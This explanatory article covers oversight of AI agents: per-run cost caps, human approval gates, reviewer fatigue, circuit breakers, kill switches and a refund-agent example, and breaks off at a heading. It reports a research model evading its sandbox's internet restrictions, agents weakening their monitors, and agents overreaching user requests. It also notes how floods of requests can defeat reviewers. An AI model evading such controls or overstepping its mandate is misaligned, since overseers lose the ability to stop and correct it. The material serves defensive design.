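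Running costs have become a serious problem for companies that use agents heavily. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped users' spending on AI. It also cites a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89 percent of firms had scaled back or redesigned AI projects because of cost.

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is typically a word or part of one. An agent's bill can grow much faster than the number of steps it takes, because its software sends the whole conversation to the model again at each turn. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a task with 20 model calls sends 105,000 tokens in total, while one with 200 calls sends about 10 million. Amazon's new Ergo model costs $1 per million input tokens, according to Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*. At that price, the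 shorter task costs about 11 cents and the longer one about $10, before counting the model's output. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap.

Microsoft built TokenOps to control an agent's costs while it is working. Its developers argue that a monthly cap acts too late because the total is known only after the money has been spent. By then, the task that overspent has finished, and the bill doesn't identify it. In a post about its Azure cloud service, Microsoft similarly compares a budget alert to a smoke detector, since the alert relies on billing data and cannot interrupt an agent stuck repeating a failed step.

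The argument is strongest against caps that rely on bills, but some newer controls check the budget before each model call. Goldstuck reports that Amazon's Bedrock Gateway, announced in December 2026, gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and can block requests that would exceed it. Even a monthly cap enforced this way is too coarse to contain one faulty task. Suppose the shop's cap is $5,000 a month and a fault raises the cost of each refund request from 5 cents to $10. At 100 requests an hour, the agent would use the month's budget in five hours, and no customer could use it until the next month. A cap of 50 cents per request would limit the cost to $50 an hour.

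TokenOps measures each run, meaning one task from its first model call to its last, including calls by any helper agents:

cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The system records which agent and which step made each call. The number of calls depends on how many times the agent repeats its loop and how many helpers it starts. The system therefore monitors the total cost and also checks for repeated actions with the same result, oversized tool responses and too many simultaneous calls. Limiting only the number of steps would be less reliable because one step can use thousands of tokens.

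An early version of TokenOps had a bug in how it counted spending across agents. In a test with a $2 budget for the whole run, a research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent. Each agent kept its own count starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The developers fixed this by giving both agents one shared record. Before each call, TokenOps can also check whether the most expensive possible response would fit in the remaining budget, much as the shop's gateway checks a refund before reserving the money.

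By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the shared record before each call and updates the shared record afterwards. This avoids a short delay but can let a run slightly exceed its budget. Azure's token limits can also be exceeded, because each gateway keeps a separate count and a response's length isn't known until it arrives. Azure's limits are also set in tokens, while finance departments set budgets in dollars, and the price of a token varies by model.

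Rate limits can help, but some aren't hard caps. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) gives an example in which a group may make 100 requests a minute and each member only 20, so one person can't use up the whole group's share. The gateway deducts an estimated token count for each model request, then corrects it when the response arrives. If the rate check fails, the gateway lets requests through, and AWS warns against relying on these limits alone for security. The shop could use them to slow down a runaway agent, but it would still need a budget that blocks calls when the check fails.

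### Halting a task or finishing it cheaply

A strict cap can waste money when a task is nearly done. Suppose a shop gives an agent a $2 budget to write a sales report, and the agent has spent $1.95 and needs another 10 cents to finish. Stopping it saves 10 cents but leaves the shop with no finished report for the $1.95. That money is gone either way, so the shop should compare the 10 cents with the value of the finished report.

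It is hard to tell whether the report is nearly finished, because an agent stuck in a loop may always seem to need just one more step, and its own estimate is poor evidence. TokenOps therefore intervenes before the cap, at about 80 percent of the budget, or $1.60 here. It switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with what it already has. If the next response might still cost too much, TokenOps limits its length or, as a last resort, halts the run. It also halts a run that reaches the cap, makes too many calls, or keeps repeating a step after a correction. An operator can then decide whether to resume the run.

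Microsoft reports that in 27 trials using two open-source agent systems, TokenOps reduced the average cost per run by 79 percent, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and raised the number of runs that succeeded within the cap from 18 to 26. The test was small and run by the system's developers. It compared TokenOps only with having no cost control, so it can't show whether steering works better than halting. TokenOps also doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and a wrong answer may be worth less than no answer, even if it is cheap.

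*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats a run that uses its whole budget and produces nothing as a failure, even if it stays within the cap. The system it describes lets an agent research and plan freely at first. If spending grows without any output, the system restricts the agent to actions that save a draft, a checkpoint or a partial result. In the paper's evaluation, this eliminated runs that ended with no output, and agents completed 86.9 percent of tasks under the full set of controls. For the sales report, a saved draft would let a person finish the work or decide whether to spend more on it.

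Companies can steer people's use of AI in a similar way. AWS's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how the software company Jamf tracks each engineer's daily spending and restricts access to certain models as the engineer approaches the budget, without interrupting active sessions.

An agent can also plan its own spending if it knows the budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training agents with the original and remaining budget included in their input. The trained agents also adapted to budgets and environments they had not seen in training. Agents trained this way could reach the cap less often, but the cap is still necessary because an agent may ignore the stated budget, just as it may ignore an instruction.

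Switching the refund agent to a cheaper model could cost the shop more than it saves. If the switch cuts the cost of processing a refund from 5 cents to 1 cent, the shop saves $40 on 1,000 refunds, but one additional wrong refund of $40 cancels that saving. When a conversation approaches its running-cost cap, the agent should pass it to a person with a short summary of the order and the claim, rather than switch to a cheaper model.

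A halt also must not interrupt a payment. If the shop cuts off the model after the gateway has reserved $75 for a jacket, the gateway should still finish the payment and confirm it, or release the money if the payment fails. These steps need no model calls, so they add nothing to the model bill. The shop can then send the customer a standard message with the result.

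## Deciding when a person must approve

At several of the shop's caps, the agent passes the case to a person. So far the gateway has either allowed a tool call or refused it, and staff have had to start each refused case from scratch. The gateway can also hold the call until someone decides and, if they approve, carry out exactly what the agent requested. The approval threshold is the point above which an action waits for a person's decision.

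*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example for agents that manage software on Kubernetes. The gateway lets the agent read logs immediately, holds a request to restart a live service until a person approves it, and refuses any request to cut a service to zero running copies, which nobody can approve. The shop could likewise allow refunds up to $100, hold those between $100 and $1,000 for approval, and refuse anything larger.

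In that paper's code, "hold" consists of two values, one that permits the call and one that requires approval. A gateway that read only the first value would let every held call through, so Lind should test that a held refund waits for approval.

### What makes a request wait

A payment amount is the easiest approval trigger to write. The executives interviewed in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* also refer a payment to a person for approval when the activity is unfamiliar or the information conflicts. The shop's triggers might look like this.

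| Trigger | The shop's rule | Cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The agent's refunds on one order would pass $100 | 5 |
| Conflicting records | The customer reports a missing parcel, but the courier has a signature | 4 |
| Unusual activity | The customer's third claim in 30 days, or a claim from a day-old account | 3 |
| Customer's request | The customer asks for a person | 3 |
| Irreversible action | An address change on an order over $100, if the agent ever gets that tool | 0 |

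The irreversibility rule follows from the earlier test of whether the agent can undo a mistake. Unlike the other triggers, a request to speak to a person may involve no tool call to hold, only a conversation to hand over.

As with the 90-day rule, the gateway should take these facts from the shop's own records. If the agent decided which cases were doubtful, it would never send a person the cases where it was confident but wrong.

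Some products require the user to watch the agent work, which is stricter than asking for approval but less strict than refusing the task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator requires this on sensitive sites such as email. It also asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks.

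### One approval, step by step

In Podala Narasimha's design, the reviewer sees who made the request, the reason for it, the exact inputs and a preview of the result. The approval covers only that call, and it expires. Applied to Maria Ortiz's $300 coat, the procedure would work like this:

1. The agent requests a $300 refund. The gateway holds the call and tells the agent that a person will decide. The agent should pass this on to Ortiz without promising her the money.
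2. The gateway computes a hash of the tool's name and inputs. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint, so changing $300 to $301 produces a different one.
3. The supervisor sees the request, the rule that stopped it, Ortiz's photo of the zip, and the effect of approving: $300 goes to the card that paid for the coat, and the shop cannot recall it.
4. If she approves, the gateway stores her name, the hash and an expiry time, perhaps 30 minutes away.
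5. Before paying, the gateway computes the hash again from the call it is about to send. It pays only if the two match, the approval is still valid, and the other rules still permit the refund.
6. The gateway marks the approval as used.

The hash prevents the agent from getting approval for one refund and then issuing a different one. The same refund can still go out twice before the approval expires, because identical calls have identical hashes. Step 6 prevents this, and the shop can also include the gateway's permanent refund number among the inputs.

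The checks in step 5 matter because circumstances can change while a call waits for approval. For example, a clerk might refund the coat by phone. In Podala Narasimha's example, an engineer approves restarting a payments service, and Kubernetes still applies its own rules before the restart.

Brandt also has to decide which caps an approval can lift. Ortiz's $300 refund exceeds both the $100 limit and the $200 customer cap. Both exist partly to bring in a person, so the supervisor's approval should lift them for this refund. The hourly and daily caps limit the shop's total loss, so a supervisor shouldn't be able to exceed them by approving refunds one at a time.

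The reviewer needs to see the relevant history along with the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A $100 refund looks harmless unless the screen also shows two earlier refunds for the same coat. The agent's stated reason is useful, but the model wrote it and a dishonest customer may have influenced it, so the order and payment records should appear beside it.

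Many existing approval prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

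### What reviewers cost

If 15 of the shop's 100 hourly requests need review and each review takes four minutes, one reviewer is fully occupied. If Brandt lowered the threshold to $50 and that added 30 cases an hour, the 45 reviews would take 180 minutes and require three reviewers. At $20 an hour around the clock, one reviewer costs $480 a day and three cost $1,440, compared with $120 a day to run the agent.

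A fully occupied reviewer is also too few. Requests arrive unevenly, and someone with no spare time never catches up after a busy spell. The standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives these average waits:

| Held requests an hour | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 80% | 16 minutes |
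| 15 | 1 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 15 | 2 | 50% | Under 2 minutes |
| 45 | 3 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 45 | 4 | 75% | 2 minutes |

The second reviewer can answer emails between cases, so the shop doesn't lose all of that time. But it should plan for two people at 15 requests an hour.

Each review costs about $1.33 in staff time, so checking $200 refunds pays for itself if at least one in 150 is wrong and reviewers catch every mistake.

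### Whether reviewers really decide

Reviewers don't catch every mistake, and they may stop paying close attention when they see many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. If 99 percent of the shop's held refunds were correct, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 percent. The same users do push back on some decisions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes.

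Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

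The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check could replace the prompts. Its data from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent under the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between the groups may explain part of that gap.

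If the shop's supervisors caught only 13.6 percent of wrong refunds, reviewing the $200 refunds would lose money unless about one in 20 or more of them were wrong.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve too much in short sessions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user requested. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40 percent of those actions. About a third of these participants let the assistant add $12 of travel insurance or buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

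Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, which left most decisions for later. They received fewer approval requests, about 11 on average, but approved 67 percent of the actions they saw that they hadn't requested. They saw only the actions their own rules sent them, so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the group blocked less overreach in total, and being asked less often didn't make people stricter.

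People's confidence is also a poor sign of whether they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic tests. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

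Other users let the agent act without asking. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

### The case for keeping a person

The Basware executive warns in TechRadar that a reviewer with a few hundred recommendations to clear by lunchtime is only clicking, which makes the approval a formality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it. For example, a supervisor who no longer handles returns may forget how to spot a worn zip.

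Both objections have merit, but much of the evidence comes from people with little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In five of the nine, online workers judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A returns supervisor looking at a torn jacket is closer to those experts than to Anthropic's testers, but none of these experiments tested refund staff.

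People also catch some things that software misses. Anthropic's testers blocked six dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, although the check blocked 800 that testers approved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Podala Narasimha's more basic reason for human review is that rules can forbid known bad inputs but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

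The shop should therefore keep human approval for a small number of cases where the supervisor has something to find out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows in a simulation how sending more cases to a person can let more harm through. The model assumes this chance that a reviewer judges a case correctly:

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (cases already reviewed − capacity)

In Turan's simulation, reviewers make no mistakes up to their capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases is 60 percent accurate at 45 cases and falls to the minimum of 20 percent at 65. On 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, referring everything to this reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Referring only 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the shop shouldn't use these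 numbers. The simulation also shows how an attacker could hide one bad request behind dozens of harmless ones, which a group of fraudsters could try with small claims.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

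Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies that change the reviewer's work as well as the screen. In one, reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. The supervisor would look at Ortiz's photo and order, enter the refund she thinks is right, and then see the agent's $300. This takes longer, so the shop might reserve it for refunds over $200.

Another remedy is to plant errors among the real cases. A supervisor who reviews 120 cases in an eight-hour shift could receive three invented claims that she should refuse, or 60 over 20 shifts. If she refuses only 20 of them, Brandt has evidence of a problem that an approval rate would not show. The gateway must never pay a planted claim, even if the supervisor approves it.

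Planted errors may also sharpen attention, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases, but the result suggests that the effect of an occasional reminder won't last a whole shift.

The shop can also watch review times. If they fall from four minutes to 40 seconds while the approval rate stays the same, the supervisor has probably stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever the company measures. Planted errors are harder to game than review times, because a supervisor who knows about the timer can leave each case open for four minutes without checking it.

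Breaks and rotation are simpler. Supervisors could spend part of each week handling returns without the agent, which would also keep their knowledge of the goods current. Their pay shouldn't depend on how fast the queue moves. TechRadar's executive adds that reviewers must be free to refuse, which they won't be if every refusal requires a written justification and an approval takes one click.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

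The shop can change its approval threshold as an agent builds a record. TechRadar's executive describes three levels. An Advisor only recommends, a Collaborator acts within agreed limits while a person reviews the exceptions, and an Operator works alone within tested limits. The shop's agent is a Collaborator. An agent should move up one process at a time when there is evidence that it is accurate and its work needs little rework, and move back down when accuracy and rework get worse. The executive observes that most deployment plans describe only how agents move up.

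Agents often gain authority through use, without any formal decision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so some had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

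A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. If Brandt raised the limit because supervisors had approved 99 percent of refunds, she might be relying on approvals they gave without paying attention.

She needs a sample that someone has checked independently. Suppose she is thinking of raising the limit to $150, and refunds between $100 and $150 average $125. Each review costs $1.33, so raising the limit saves money only if no more than about 1 percent of those refunds are wrong.

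A second person checks 300 of these refunds, which takes 20 hours and costs $400. If all 300 are correct, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because at a 1 percent error rate that would happen only about 5 percent of the time. Thirty correct refunds would be weak evidence, because at the same error rate that would happen 74 percent of the time.

Past refunds can't show how customers will respond to the new limit. Once people learn that the agent pays up to $150 without human review, some will claim $149. Brandt should keep sampling after the change and restore the old limit on the day a sample looks bad, without waiting for 300 more cases. If Lind replaces the model or rewrites its instructions, the old record may no longer apply, so she should lower the limit until the new version has been through its own checks.

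### California's 15-minute rule

From January 1, 2027, *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026) will also require businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally to give Californian customers a way to reach a person. The invented shop refunds about $35 million a year, so the law would cover it only if refunds were less than 7 percent of its revenue.

During regular business hours, the company must offer a simple way to ask for a human on every platform where it provides customer service. When a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

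- connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes
- give a specific appointment time, within one business day of the request, when a person will call or connect

The company must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait, including escalation queues, under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The company may not pass its chatbot off as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

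A violation can cost up to $5,000 the first time and up to $10,000 each time after that. Only public prosecutors can sue. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to comply, so one 20-minute wait wouldn't necessarily break the law. A company that routinely staffed its queue for 16-minute waits and offered no appointments would have a harder time defending itself.

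The law requires companies to let customers talk to a person, but it doesn't require that person to have the authority to approve anything. A company could connect Ortiz to a contractor in ten minutes and still leave her $300 refund waiting for a supervisor. The shop would serve her better by sending her directly to someone who can decide on the refund.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) sets out the arguments over the bill. Labor unions supported it because chatbots get stuck in loops and waste customers' time on problems a person could solve. InternetWorks opposed the bill, arguing that it applies the same deadlines to very different services, from free apps to online marketplaces. The final text excludes services that offer a free option.

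PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building transfers to a person into their AI service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. The pricing change gives companies one less reason to keep customers talking to the software.

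## Stopping an agent automatically

A customer can usually wait 15 minutes for a person. A faulty agent can do a lot of damage in that time, which a simple formula estimates:

damage = harmful actions per second × (seconds to detect + seconds to decide + seconds to stop) + actions already under way

Malhotra's cleanup agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, or 2.2 a second. If people had needed five minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, it could have deleted about 670 at that pace, assuming there were that many. Controls that act at machine speed remove human reaction times from this delay.

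The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, published a similar calculation in its 2010 *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. In its example, a faulty trading program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the fault, the program can place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

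Any of the three delays can be the longest. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions in its test environment. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should stop, and someone shut it down manually about 2.5 hours later.

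OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, which can, within 35 seconds, stop a research job from getting more output from a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, so they don't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permission checks so that the system doesn't have to repeat each one. At the cleanup agent's pace, 35 seconds would allow about 78 deletions.

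Detection can take much longer than that. An executive at the security company Mitiga recounts in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

The shop's caps slow a runaway refund agent but don't stop it. Once bad refunds have used up the allowance, honest customers can't get refunds.

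### Tripwires

A tripwire is an automatic alarm that goes off when an agent's combined activity departs from its normal pattern. Malhotra's team used one on an agent that investigated failed software tests. The agent opened a separate investigation for each failed job, and the team tracked how many it opened per hour. One morning the count rose well above normal, and the tripwire alerted the engineer on call.

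Each investigation looked reasonable because each job had failed. Together, the investigations showed that one infrastructure fault had caused the same error in dozens of jobs. A rule that checked each action separately would have allowed every investigation. The team left the agent running and added guidance to look for a shared cause before opening more investigations. When the pattern recurred, the agent grouped the failures.

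Like a budget alert, a tripwire responds only after the agent has acted. That delay is acceptable for an unnecessary investigation, which costs little, but the shop can't easily recover a bad refund, so it needs tripwires in addition to its caps. Malhotra stresses that someone has to receive the alarm. The most serious alarms should also stop the agent without waiting for Brandt.

The figures should come from the payment tool's records. The Mitiga executive warns that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises companies not to accept an agent's account of its own actions as evidence.

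### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent or tool after predefined signs of failure. Software engineers borrowed the term from electrical circuits, so a "closed" breaker, confusingly, means the agent or tool is running.

| State | Engineers' name | What the agent may do | What ends this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Closed | Anything its caps allow | A set sign of failure suspends it |
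| Suspended | Open | Nothing that the breaker covers | A waiting period or a person's decision starts a trial |
| Limited trial | Half-open | A few actions under observation | Success restores normal operation, and failure suspends it again |

In Podala Narasimha's design for agents on Kubernetes, the breaker trips after repeated failed attempts to fix the same thing, repeated refusals under the rules, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. It then hands the problem to a person.

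For example, an agent might keep restarting a service that is failing because of a fault in a separate database. The rules permit each restart, but the restarts don't help and together they make the outage worse. The breaker ends the loop after a fixed number of attempts. Podala Narasimha considers loops like this the most likely harm in practice, since they don't require an attacker. The paper reports no tests of the design, and it leaves companies to choose the number of attempts.

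At the shop, the breaker might trip after three failed payments on one order, or after 20 refusals by the gateway in ten minutes.

Many circuit breakers start the trial automatically after a short wait. This works well if the breaker tripped because the payment service was down, since one successful refund shows that the service is back. But if it tripped because the agent was approving too many claims, a successful refund doesn't show that the customer was owed the money, so a person should decide when to start the trial.

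### Kill switches

A kill switch stops an agent, a tool or all agents at once. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a Cedar rule for emergencies:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action,
  resource
);
```

The rule doesn't specify a caller, tool or gateway, so it blocks every tool call. Because prohibitions override permissions in Cedar, Lind doesn't have to find and remove the rules that normally allow refunds. Another AWS rule blocks a single user.

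Brandt should normally use the narrower rule that turns off only the refund tool. The emergency rule also blocks the tool that passes a conversation to a person, so customers would be talking to an agent that can't give refunds or transfer them to staff. If the shop has to use the emergency rule, its chat software needs another way for customers to reach staff.

Either rule affects only calls that pass through the gateway. Podala Narasimha's kill switch also acts outside it. In a single, rehearsed action, it revokes the agent's credentials, shuts down its running copies, blocks its network access and ends its gateway sessions. If the gateway is the agent's only route to its tools, revoking its identity is enough to stop it from using them, even if the program keeps running. Similarly, a research process in Control Room may continue after losing its access to the model.

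Credentials matter when stopping an agent because it may use several services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. Participants noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can still reach other tools.

A revoked credential may also keep working for a while. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds an hour with a token that lasts an hour, and the gateway doesn't check whether the token has been revoked, the agent could issue up to 1,000 more. With a five-minute token, it could issue up to about 83. The gateway can avoid the problem by checking the agent's status before each payment.

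Commercial kill switches usually leave the decision to stop an agent to a person. In November, the security company CrowdStrike released one that stops an agent at the gateway, prevents it from relaunching and cuts off its network access. An authorized administrator has to trigger it, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. The same article describes a product from Trust3 AI that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls too low.

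Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. A kill switch acts at machine speed only if a tripwire or circuit breaker can trigger it, but then a false alarm from either can also stop an agent.

### Payments in progress

A sudden stop can catch refunds partway through. The gateway should treat them differently depending on how far they have gone.

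| Stage of the refund | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Agent has requested it, but the gateway hasn't reserved the money | Refuse it and pass the claim to staff |
| Gateway has reserved the money but hasn't sent it | Hold it until a person approves or cancels it |
| Payment tool has the request but hasn't confirmed payment | Keep the money reserved and check the tool's records |
| Customer has the money | Add it to a list for review |

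When a breaker stops an agent because its approvals look suspicious, the refund itself may be improper, so completing a payment already reserved for it could add to the loss. A halt over running costs doesn't raise this concern.

Staff who take over a claim should keep the refund number the gateway assigned. Otherwise, a clerk might issue a second refund while the first is still waiting for confirmation.

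### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the order system of Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, malfunctioned and sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes, causing a loss of more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In the preceding days, a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A setting that activated the new software on the other servers activated Power Peg on the eighth.

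Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so this time it didn't stop. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades.

From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

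When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up on their monitoring screen. But the screen didn't show the firm's limits, raised no automatic alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

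While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their loss limits.

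The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires brokers to have controls designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders of the wrong size or price, judged individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

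The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC considered post-trade checks alone inadequate because faulty orders would already have reached the market.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule remains in force, and FINRA still expects firms to maintain controls that act before a trade, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*.

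### What carries over to refunds

The shop can apply much of the rule. Its gateway can check each refund before paying it, cap the total, and reject duplicates. The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The shop can likewise compare refunds with claims. If the agent issued 1,000 refunds in an hour when customers made 125 claims, the shop would know something was wrong without checking the reason for each refund.

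A refund's correctness is harder to check than an order's size. Each of Knight's 212 orders specified a number of shares, so software could have determined when to stop. The shop owes a customer $75 if the jacket arrived torn, but it may never find out whether it did. Its tripwires can detect a change in the agent's behavior but will miss an agent that has wrongly paid 5 percent of claims since its first day.

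Exchanges can also cancel some obviously mistaken trades, as they did in January 2010 after errors sent one company's shares down about 35 percent. The shop can only ask customers to return the money.

### Tripwires for the shop

Suppose the refund agent normally pays 100 claims an hour and rejects about 25, so its approval rate is 80 percent. Brandt chooses three tripwires.

| Measure | Normal | Alarm | Automatic response |
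|---|---|---|---|
| Claims approved in each batch of 50 | About 40 | 48 or more | Suspend the refund tool at 50 |
| Refunds to one customer in a day | 1 or 2 | 4 | Send that customer's further claims to staff |
| Total refunds in an hour, compared with the forecast | $4,000 | $5,500 | The hourly cap stops payments at $6,000 |

The count per customer should combine accounts that share a delivery address or payment card, because a fraudster can easily open more accounts. The forecast should depend on how many orders the shop has recently delivered, so that it rises after Christmas.

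A check on the approval rate will sometimes raise a false alarm because a batch can, by chance, contain very few bad claims. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of deserving approval, at least 48 in a batch of 50 will deserve it about 0.13 percent of the time. The agent processes 60 batches a day, so this will happen about once every 13 days.

Now suppose a faulty update raises the approval rate to 95 percent. A lower threshold detects the fault sooner but causes more false alarms:

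| Alarm when the agent approves | False alarms from a healthy agent | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 47 or more of 50 | One every 3 days | 32 minutes |
| 48 or more | One every 13 days | 44 minutes |
| 49 or more | One every 12 weeks | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| All 50 | One every 3 years | 5 hours 12 minutes |

The fault adds about 19 bad refunds an hour, worth $750. An alarm at 48 would limit the average loss to about $560, compared with $3,900 for an alarm at 50. But if a real fault occurs only once every three months, the lower threshold will give Brandt about seven false alarms for each real one.

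She can tolerate that if each alarm only requires her to look at some refunds. Suspending the agent affects customers, so she does it only when the agent approves 50 out of 50. An agent that approves everything will reach that number in its first full batch.

The calculation assumes that claims are unrelated. If a courier crushes a van full of parcels, the agent might correctly approve 50 claims in a row. Brandt should test the thresholds on last year's records to see how often they would have been triggered.

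### How automatic stops fail

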